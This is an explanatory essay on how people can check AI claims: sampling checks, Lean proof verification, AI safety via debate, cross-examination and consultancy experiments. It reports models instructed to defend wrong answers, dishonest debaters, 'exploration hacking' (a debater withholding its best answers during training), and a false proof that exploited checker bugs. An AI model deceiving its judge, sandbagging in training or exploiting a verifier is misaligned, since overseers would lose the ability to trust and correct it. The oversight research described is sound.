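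A clinical guideline would be a better description to use. Someone could write it as a series of questions for a clinician, with a rule for combining the answers, and an AI could then prove that it had followed the rule. But the result might depend on a single finding, such as the carbon dioxide level in his blood, and then the computation would not be robust enough to verify with a small sample of checks. He would also need a clinician to answer the sampled questions, and if he had one, he could ask them whether to go to hospital.

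## How many checks does a fallible human questioner need?

The verifiers in these protocols are programs, which, unlike people, don't misread numbers or lose concentration. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a protocol in which the verifier is a person, and which allows for that person's mistakes.

The main example is a conference schedule drawn up by a language model. The model claims that the schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser must decide whether to accept the claim. Before asking anything, she lists every requirement the schedule must meet. Each session has to fit the hours when its speakers and room are free, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. She then asks the model about one requirement at a time. If she asks whether Lee can attend both a keynote and a panel, the model has to point to the two entries, and she compares them with the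 originals. If the panel starts at 10:15 and the keynote doesn't end until 10:30, the schedule fails.

### Questions that count and questions that don't

The review follows four rules:

1. The schedule and the records stay fixed. If the model changes the schedule, the review starts again.
2. Each check must have a known maximum chance of passing a false claim, however the model answers.
3. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold she set in advance.
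4. One failed check rejects the claim. So does running out of time, so a rejected claim may still be true.

Questions that only clarify add no evidence that the model's work is correct. The organiser might ask the model to explain an entry, and the explanation could help her decide where to look next, but the model could explain a schedule with a conflict equally well. The question about Lee does provide evidence, because the times are on record and nothing the model says can change them.

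Choosing requirements at random gives each check a known minimum chance of catching a conflict. If the organiser always started with the keynotes, she might run out of time before reaching a conflict among the smaller sessions. If she picks at random from a complete list of 20 requirements, each check has at least a 1-in-20 chance of catching a schedule that breaks one or more of them.

By this standard, most questions a patient would naturally ask a chatbot are clarification. For example, "Which finding would have changed your advice?" is a sensible question, but nobody knows how often a chatbot that gave wrong advice would also answer it badly.

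### Two guarantees that pull against each other

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check the organiser does properly, and *c* the lowest chance that she does a check properly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check she doesn't do properly, so its chance of passing any one check is at most *f* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The first guarantee is that a false claim passes *n* checks with probability at most *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ. The organiser accepts the claim only when this product has fallen to her chosen limit, such as 5%. The limit holds even if the model is lying and adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

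The second guarantee is that the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least *a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₙ*c*ₙ, where *aᵢ* is the lowest chance that an honest model supplies what check *i* needs.

The rounds don't have to be independent for their probabilities to be multiplied, because each figure has to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. The organiser can also stop as soon as she reaches the threshold. If she started with £1 and staked all her money on each check, a pass would multiply it by 1/*f* and a failure would lose it all. If the claim is false, these bets are at best fair, so her £1 would reach £20 at most one time in twenty.

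Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time, and the organiser does 90% of her checks properly. Then *f* is 0.55. With five checks, the chance of accepting a false claim is 5.03%, just over the limit, so she needs a sixth. But even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives six checks is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If she did 99% of her checks properly, five would be enough, and a true claim would survive them at least 95% of the time.

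More questions make it harder for true claims to pass, as well as false ones, because each check is another chance for the model to cite the wrong record or for the organiser to misread the right one. If her time is limited, more checks also leave less time for each. The limit on false acceptances sets the minimum number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets the maximum. In one of Zhang and colleagues' illustrations, any number from 2 to 11 meets both limits, but in other cases no number does.

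### Why one conflict is so hard to find

With 20 requirements, the number of checks depends mostly on how many of them a false schedule breaks. The table is for an organiser who makes no mistakes and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a false schedule.

| Requirements broken | Random draws needed | Draws needed if she never repeats one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 59 | 19 |
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 | 7 |

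If only one requirement is broken, making 59 random draws is wasteful, because checking all 20 requirements would find it. Even if she avoids repeats, she needs 19 checks, just one fewer than the whole list. Nine draws are enough if 30% of the requirements are broken, but she can rely on this only if she has reason to think that a bad schedule would break at least that many. Chen and colleagues' robustness condition requires the same kind of assurance.

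Zhang and colleagues work through a longer schedule, with ten sessions and 100 requirements. An organiser who does 90% of her checks properly would need 332 random draws. If she followed her own suspicions in four rounds out of five and drew at random in the fifth, she would need 1,663 rounds, because only the random draws have a guaranteed chance of finding a conflict. She may well find one sooner by following her suspicions, but if she finds nothing that way, she can't tell whether the schedule is sound or she was looking in the wrong places.

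The guarantee also covers only one review of one schedule. Suppose the model submits twenty false schedules in turn, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing review. The chance that the organiser accepts at least one is about 64%. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot to revise its answer until it passes runs this risk.

### Making a single error easier to find

Some calculations allow a much better check than recalculating random parts of the answer. Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two 20 × 20 matrices (tables of numbers) and gives a result with 400 entries. If one entry is wrong, recalculating a random entry has a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. A reviewer who picks from all 400 entries each time would need 1,197 checks to bring the chance of missing the error below 5%.

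The mathematician Rusins Freivalds published a better method in 1977. The reviewer tosses a coin for each of the result's 20 columns to decide whether to include it, then adds up the chosen columns. She can use the two original matrices to work out what these sums should be, without multiplying the matrices together. A single wrong entry makes the sums disagree whenever its column is chosen, which happens half the time. Several wrong entries may cancel out for some choices of columns, but never for more than half of them. Each check therefore has a *q* of ½, however few errors there are.

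Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with doing the full multiplication once. The reviewer has the same total effort and calculating tool in both cases. They limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5% and of rejecting a true one to 10%. The rows for four and six checks were calculated with their formulas.

| Review | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
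|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication, once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 86.6% |

The full multiplication would catch every error if the reviewer did it perfectly, but the example assumes she gets it wrong up to 6.2% of the time. Five smaller checks meet both limits because an error goes undetected only if all five miss it. With four checks, she would accept too many false claims, and with six she would reject too many true ones.

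This advantage depends on figures for "cognitive load", meaning how much a person has to read and keep in mind, that Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If the full multiplication imposed half the assumed load, its figures would be 3.4% and 96.6%, and it would also meet both limits. The example shows that splitting up a review can help, but not how often it does.

It also leaves little for the respondent to do. Zhang and colleagues point out that the reviewer can check a submitted matrix without any conversation, and that an honest model's replies about the schedule contain only what the organiser could work out from the records. The model saves her some searching, but her confidence comes entirely from comparing its replies with something it doesn't control.

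### Simulations with a model as the questioner

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests a looser procedure in experiments without human participants. One language model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five smaller claims. A second model, usually a weaker one, accepts the answer, rejects it or challenges the claim it finds most doubtful. The first model may defend its answer or change it.

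The researchers looked at answers that the questioner accepted and the respondent never changed. They used the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many academic subjects. The last column of the table shows how confident a judge should be in an answer after such an acceptance, if the judge started out 50% sure of it.

| Test | Respondent / questioner | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted | Judge's confidence |
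|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 92% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 82% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 44% |

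On GPQA Diamond, the questioner's acceptance was good evidence that an answer was right. Of the Sonnet answers that Haiku accepted unchanged, 93.5% were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. But Haiku failed to accept a third of Sonnet's right first answers, and GPT-5.4-mini failed to accept nearly half of GPT-5.4's. A third pair of models, from Google, made only eight wrong first answers, too few to show how well its questioner caught them.

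On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The difference could be due to chance, but its approval clearly didn't indicate that an answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues suggest it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A layperson questioning a specialist could easily do the same.

They also tested deliberate deception on GPQA Diamond by giving Sonnet the correct answer and telling it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference small enough to be chance.

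Haiku therefore accepted a smaller share of these planted errors than of Sonnet's honest errors, of which it accepted 15%. Sonnet had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including easy ones where Haiku could see the mistake, whereas its honest errors came on questions it had found hard itself. So the lower share probably doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch.

These results do not test the two guarantees, because the questioner ran no checks with a known *q*. It could also accept an answer without asking anything, and may often have done so. In an earlier run with Sonnet and Haiku, Sedoc and colleagues counted roughly three model calls per question. A verdict with no questioning takes two calls, and each challenge adds two more. At that average, at least half of the answers must have received a verdict without a question from Haiku.

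### When a program does the checking

In mathematics, an exact checker can replace all the questions. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. In the protocol's terms, this is a single check with a *q* of almost zero and hardly any risk of a mistake in carrying it out, however capable or dishonest the prover is.

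OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas, with a machine-checked proof in Lean. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was false. He did not have to cross-examine the model to conclude this.

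Someone still had to check what the model had proved. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the formal statement without judging the proof. He found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound on the running time that still refutes the hypothesis. The theorem is true and important, but it won't help anyone solve a real problem faster. Szeider calculated that on any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm tries every possibility.

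Reading the statement is much less work than reading the proof, but the reader can still make mistakes. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set always reaches a highest value. One Lean version leaves out the condition that the set must contain at least one point, which makes the statement false. Another is trivially true and has nothing to do with the theorem. Lean would accept a proof of the trivial version, and a user who could not read the code might think the model had proved the real theorem.

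Such mistakes are common when models write the statements. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated ordinary mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well-formed, but only 57.7% passed the study's test of whether they meant the same as the original. A tool called comparator can confirm that a proof establishes exactly the statement a person wrote beforehand, but, as *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) points out, it cannot check whether that statement expresses what the person meant. One catalogue of open problems described in that paper therefore has two reviewers approve each statement before anyone writes a proof.

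The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, which Lean accepted although it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on the forum Tildes, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they released a fix within an hour of the bug report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the bug could also get past comparator. A second, independently written checker had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. For reasons like this, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

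Clarifying questions are still useful after a proof has been checked. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that as a student he spent hours checking every step of a difficult proof, but when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He now recommends asking an AI for help with a step that doesn't make sense. Such questions can help a reader understand a proof already known to be correct, and a misleading answer does less harm because the theorem doesn't depend on it.

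### Which everyday questions have a bound?

A few everyday claims resemble the conference schedule. A traveller can compare each connection in an itinerary with the timetable. Someone who has had a chatbot fill in a tax return can check each figure against a payslip or receipt. There are usually few enough connections or figures to check them all.

When a list is long, it often helps to test a weaker claim than that every item is sound. Suppose a chatbot writes a report with 200 references. If only one is invented, a reader who picks references at random, with repeats allowed, would need 598 draws for a 95% chance of finding it, and would do better to look up all 200. But if 10% or more are invented, 29 draws give at least a 95% chance of finding one and rejecting the report. These checks cover only whether the references exist. A real source may not support the claim it is cited for, or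 may itself be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements, matters of taste and claims for which the evidence is unavailable. Much of what people most want to ask an AI also falls outside the method, because nobody can list all the ways the answer might be wrong. For example, there is a true answer to whether a man with asthma can safely wait until tomorrow, but he has no complete list of requirements to draw from.

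Researchers could put the same questions to a chatbot in thousands of past cases and measure how often the questions failed to expose wrong advice. That rate would be useful, but it would be an average. Haiku, as the questioner, let through 15% of wrong answers on GPQA Diamond and 32% on a harder test, and a patient cannot know which test his own case resembles.

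## What does a second expert add to the questioning?

An organiser who checks a schedule at random will find a mistake only if she happens to pick a requirement it breaks. Another AI might be able to tell her which one to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases its proposal on this idea, since each debater can win by showing the judge where the other has gone wrong.

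OpenAI compared AI debate to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. That comparison alone is not encouraging, because Levett and Kovera's mock jurors responded to opposing experts by distrusting expert testimony in general. But those jurors had to weigh one whole case against another, whereas the two AIs in a debate narrow their disagreement until the judge has only one small point to settle.

### How a debate narrows

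In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice now says "Hawaii", she loses, because she has abandoned Alaska. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the choice, not everything relevant to it.

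A long sum shows how much work this can save. Suppose a company's 1,024 receipts add up to £40,200, but Alice claims that the total is £40,250. The judge has time to look at one receipt. In each round, Alice must split the total she is defending into two subtotals, and Bob chooses which one to dispute. (Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.)

| Round | Total Alice defends | Her two subtotals | Bob disputes |
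|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receipts 1–1,024: £40,250 | 1–512: £20,150; 513–1,024: £20,100 | 1–512 |
| 2 | Receipts 1–512: £20,150 | 1–256: £9,900; 257–512: £10,250 | 257–512 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | Receipts 301–302: £81 | 301: £19; 302: £62 | 302 |

The judge looks at receipt 302, which is for £12, and Alice loses. Bob would always have had a false subtotal to dispute, even if Alice had put the extra £50 elsewhere or spread it over many receipts, because two correct subtotals cannot add up to a wrong total. If Alice's figures had all been true, Bob would have ended up disputing a correct receipt. A million receipts would take only 20 rounds.

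Without Bob's help, the judge could have asked Alice for the same subtotals but wouldn't have known which ones to doubt. If only receipt 302 was wrong and the judge chose a half at random each time, she would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

However, the evidence a debater points to must be genuine. Irving and colleagues say that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. The whole method also depends on their claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question.

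### What a debate can settle in theory

A judge who works alone can answer only questions that are easy for her. If an AI can suggest a solution, she can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. A second AI that looks for flaws in the solution lets her answer harder questions, and each further reply lets her answer still harder ones. If the number of replies can grow with the size of the question, debate covers every problem in the large class PSPACE, a result written as DEBATE = PSPACE. Shamir showed that a single prover can also handle this class. The debate result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which for the hardest of these problems would take unlimited computing power.

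In the board game Go, for example, a novice cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but she can watch two equally strong programs play the game to the end and count the score.

Unlike Shamir's result, DEBATE = PSPACE relativises, because the judge can put the last disputed question to an oracle, such as a doctor. Debate can therefore settle whether an expert would say yes to an odd or even number of 100,000 records, which a single prover could usually lie about without being caught. Alice says whether each half of the records contains an odd or even number of yeses, and Bob disputes a half where she is wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half until, after at most 17 rounds, they are arguing about a single record, the only one the expert has to judge. But Bob must be able to predict the expert's answers well enough to know which half is wrong.

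### Questioning a copy that has not heard the rest

In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debates with people in place of the AIs. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about tricky physics problems in which one debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The dishonest debater could often avoid a question by pretending not to understand it, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument.

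The team therefore made the debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time, but somebody had to choose the claim. Beth Barnes, one of the researchers, explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that if two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a judge who knows no physics can only guess which one to investigate. The debaters know which mistake is real, so the rules let them choose in exchange for a small part of their score. An honest debater can regain these points by reaching the mistake, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without finding any.

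Narrowing the debate revealed another problem. Debaters could change what their words meant. In an example adapted from Barnes and colleagues, Alice claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She argues that there are three up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10.

| Does "between 5 and 10" include 5? | Are there two primes in that range? | Can she add the two counts? |
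|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, she has counted 5 twice |
| No | No, only 7 | Yes |

Alice's argument fails on either meaning. But if Bob disputes the count, she can say she meant to include 5, and if he disputes the addition, she can say she didn't. A judge who focuses on the last exchange may find either reply reasonable.

The same thing happened in a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside. The dishonest debater sometimes used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone and sometimes the ice and the air. Bob could settle the meaning of "between" with one question, but a physics argument can contain more ambiguous terms than the debaters have space to define.

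Barnes and colleagues solve this with the cross-examination rule. The system saves a copy of Alice as soon as she makes a statement, and Bob can later ask the copy what she meant. The copy has not seen the later exchange, so it doesn't know which answer would help her. Bob disputes the addition if the copy says that the range includes 5, and the count if it says that the range excludes 5. If he asks several times and gets different answers, he can show the judge the contradiction.

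Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless because an argument can go in too many directions. A saved copy has much the same effect as the list, and so does rewinding a single AI.

### Separate rooms

Police officers do something similar when they question two suspects in separate rooms. The suspects may have agreed on a story beforehand, but neither can change a detail to fit what the other has just said. In the late 1980s, computer scientists began to study multi-prover proofs, in which a verifier questions two or more provers that cannot communicate. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund soon proved that these proofs cover a class of problems called NEXP, some of which have solutions far too long for the verifier to read. Barnes and colleagues report that the cross-examination rule extends debate from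 PSPACE to NEXP.

The rule helps most when the debaters can't fully describe a step to the judge. For example, Alice might make a false claim about the result of a long computation whose memory holds billions of digits at each step. She can describe the memory only vaguely, so she can change the details later. With the rule, Bob can ask saved copies of her about individual digits and hold her to the answers. The judge then has to read only the few digits involved in one disputed step.

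In a multi-prover proof, as in a police interview, the weaker party has to ask the right questions. Under the cross-examination rule, a rival as capable as the respondent does the questioning instead, with the goal of exposing any lie.

This is the main difference from Socrates' practice, since Socrates had to find the contradiction himself. A saved copy of Protagoras would also have had less idea which answers to avoid than Protagoras himself. But the cross-examination rule establishes only what a respondent is claiming, and Bob still has to know what is wrong with the claim.

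The closest thing in court to a saved copy is a deposition, because the witness gave it before hearing how the trial would go. Unlike a deposition, a saved copy can answer questions that nobody thought of at the time. Bob can also follow Younger's commandment never to ask a question without knowing the answer more easily than a lawyer can. Both debaters are normally copies of one model, so he can often predict what Alice's copy will say.

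That similarity may cause trouble in training, because a dishonest debater would do best if its copies agreed with each other but its opponent could not predict them. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Anything that helps a player match its partner also helps the other team predict it. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither team would want to change, so training might never stabilize.

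### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The cross-examination rule helps little if the rival doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

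Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. She picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob can quickly show that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so he knows one of her two claims is false. But if he could always tell which, he could find the factors by repeating the process with different values of X, and nobody knows a practical way to factor RSA-2048.

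Bob could present the test to the judge, with a proof that it works. Alice could reply that his proof has a mistake somewhere, though she can't say where. The judge would then hear the same complaint from both sides. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge could probably see that checking a short proof is much easier than finding the factors. In their physics debates, however, they found no such way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Any step the judge checks will be correct in an honest argument, but it will nearly always be correct in an obfuscated one too.

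In the receipts example, a second expert is useful only if it knows where the flaw is. If Bob knows from a bank statement that Alice's total is £50 too high, but not which receipt is wrong, he has to guess which half to dispute in every round. His chance of reaching the false receipt is then 1 in 1,024, the same as the judge's without him.

Experts are often in Bob's position, because they can have good reasons for a conclusion but be unable to explain every step. A doctor may recognise a dangerous case because she has seen many like it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only with arguments in which a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. Such an argument is either short or so well supported that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

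*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem differently. Its protocols make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so Bob can go through it and point to a false step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the number of steps a person has to judge stays the same however long the argument is. But Alice has to be able to write the argument out, which would be easy for 1,024 receipts and impossible for every number up to the size of RSA-2048.

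### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false claim, only to say how likely each claim is to be true. Leaving out some smaller rewards along the way, the debate works like this:

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her argument into smaller claims.
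2. Bob gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.
5. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains points in proportion to its size. If she was wrong, she loses points.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says 90% is too low. She is probably right, but Bob was off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument, because she can't find the flaw either.

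The disadvantage is that Bob can raise the same doubts about a true argument. If the argument needs all ten of its steps, he can give each a 90% chance of being true and predict that the conclusion is false. Alice can show only that he was slightly wrong about one step. To win, she needs an argument whose conclusion still holds despite small doubts about its steps.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ (the Greek letter rho). If each part of an argument has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability of ρ × ε of changing. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10. Now suppose an argument concludes that a drug works if most studies find that it does, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would require a sixth of all the studies, or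 a quarter of the favourable ones, to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

If Alice has no stable argument, she loses even when her answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They say the method needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe.

A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability. Bob's task can require a lot of computation. The bound on his effort includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and more than a billion for ten.

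Barnes commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that introduced the protocol. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for this kind of oversight.

### When the rival only has to pick at random

In October 2026, four of the same researchers simplified the method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this version, Alice says which of her smaller claims are true and which are false. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, and if he is right, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the claims at random for the next round, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument.

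In their main example, a claim counts as true if most of the relevant research papers are correct and support it. If Alice says 66 of 99 papers meet that test and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong or unsupportable. A paper picked at random from the 66 then has at least a one-in-four chance of being one of these. If she says only 50 papers meet the test, a single bad one could reverse the result, so Bob can object and win.

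In the new protocol, an honest Alice with a stable argument wins whatever Bob does. If her answer is false, Bob can always expose it by following the rules. In prover-estimator debate, the older protocol, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, which makes training harder. That protocol also guarantees good results only on average over many questions, while the new protocol's guarantee applies to each question separately.

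However, a false answer can easily survive one debate. With ρ at 4 and three rounds of narrowing, the chance of catching it in one debate is at least ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64, so 191 debates are enough to be 95% sure of catching it. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 final claims the judge would have to check if Alice split every claim into 99 parts.

Li and colleagues assume in their calculation that the judge makes no mistakes. If she wrongly rejected a true final claim 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about a 15% chance of winning all 191 debates. The judge could allow Alice a few losses, but a dishonest Alice might lose only one or two more debates than an honest one. The organiser checking a schedule had the same difficulty.

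Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. This holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge, as long as he too can find out what a person would say only by asking one. The methods behind Shamir's theorem avoid such limits by using the details of the computation, but doing the same for human judgement would require something like its source code.

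In this protocol, Bob has to understand how the conclusion depends on the claims, but he doesn't have to know which claim is false. For a majority vote, that dependence is a simple calculation that the judge's own computer could do. The protocol is close to the method of Chen and colleagues, who check a random sample of a single AI's answers. Their robustness condition is a special case of the one Li and colleagues use at each step. A rival can lead the judge to the flaw in one debate if it knows where the flaw is, but it adds much less if it doesn't.

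### What remains unsolved

*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes among its open problems with debate how to restore counterarguments and cross-examination to prover-estimator debate without bringing back obfuscated arguments. Bob gives only probabilities in that protocol, so he can't say why he doubts a claim or question a saved copy of Alice about what the claim means. AISI suggests that techniques from multi-prover proofs might help. Li and colleagues' protocol avoids obfuscated arguments but also lacks cross-examination.

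Another problem is that most real arguments depend on at least one step being right. For example, if the debaters misunderstand the question, no amount of evidence for their answer will help. The evidence may also be less varied than it looks. An AI could cite ten studies that all rely on the same faulty data, and the judge would think the conclusion much more stable than it is.

The judge's mistakes may follow a pattern too. Irving notes that both his institute and Anthropic regard systematic human error as a weakness of debate. If people reliably misjudge a certain kind of question, a dishonest debater can learn to steer every argument towards questions of that kind.

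### Does one of the debaters have to be honest?

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes, perhaps unrealistically, two equally capable AIs, one of which tells the truth. A single-prover protocol needs neither assumption. The objection is strongest when someone reads a single debate, because the winner's answer may well be false if both debaters are lying or the honest one is much weaker.

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume at least one debater is completely honest. They admit this may not be true, but defend the assumption by its effect on training. Suppose an honest debater beats a dishonest one 70% of the time, and two debaters who behave alike each win half the time. If both are lying, either can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70% by becoming honest. If both are honest and one starts to lie, its chance drops to 30%. Training that rewards winning should therefore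 push both towards honesty, even if neither was honest at the start.

Conversely, if the judge's biases let a liar win 55% of the time, training will push both debaters towards lying. The defence therefore depends on Irving and colleagues' original claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute, and obfuscated arguments are a reason to doubt that claim.

Even if complete honesty wins debates, training may not produce it. Barnes and colleagues worry that a debater may gain nothing by becoming slightly less dishonest, in which case training would never move it toward honesty. A debater could also deliberately withhold its best answers during training so that they are never rewarded, which researchers call exploration hacking. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats protection against exploration hacking as a separate requirement, along with good human input and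 a solution to obfuscated arguments.

Using two copies of one model largely meets the requirement of equal ability, although one side of a question may still be much harder to argue. But the copies also have the same gaps in their knowledge. Barnes told Filan that debate is meant to bring out what a model knows, so it won't help a robot that walks off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are. If a medical chatbot has a misconception about asthma, its copy probably has the same one and won't think to challenge it.

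Someone who asks one chatbot to criticise another's answer is holding a kind of debate, but without the training that is supposed to make debate reliable. Barnes warned that a debate transcript is good evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side has raised all the relevant criticisms. Irving and colleagues did not expect ordinary users to read debates. After training, the AI could give its answer without a debate, and the user would have to trust that training on debates had made it honest.

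## Do judges catch more errors by questioning one expert or by hearing two?

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to test whether lies are harder to defend than to refute. The usual experiment compares debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy.

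Consultancy is also the closest thing to an elenchus that researchers have tested, since the judge both asks the questions and decides. But Socrates required the answerer to say what he believed, and the expert in consultancy need not. The judge's task is easier than Socrates' in one respect, because she usually chooses between two answers and knows that one is right, so she can find the right answer by refuting the other.

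In 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people chat with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions on specialist subjects and questions about passages too long to read in the time allowed. These people did better than the model alone and better than people without it. Nobody had told the model to mislead them, so the experiment showed that people can get useful information from a fallible assistant but did not test whether they can catch a dishonest one.

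### Questions about a story the judge has not read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested how well judges did when the experts were trying to win. The experts, many of them from New York University's debate team, read a science-fiction story and argued about a hard comprehension question with two possible answers. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotes from the story that the software certified as genuine. In one arrangement, two debaters defended opposing answers. In the other, a single expert, called a consultant, defended an answer picked at random and had twice as much space per round as each debater. In both, the judge could ask questions and chose when to stop.

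Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Consultancy looks even worse when the scoring takes judges' confidence into account. Each judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% at the start and leaves scores −1. One who is 95% sure scores about −0.07 if she is right and −4.3 if she is wrong, before any deduction for extra rounds. The average was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. Judges in consultancy picked the right answer about three times in four, but they would have scored better on average by saying 50% and asking nothing.

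In 52% of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest expert. Careful questioning sometimes brought it out, but the judge had to think of the right question without having read the story. In debate, the opponent had read the story and could supply the missing quote.

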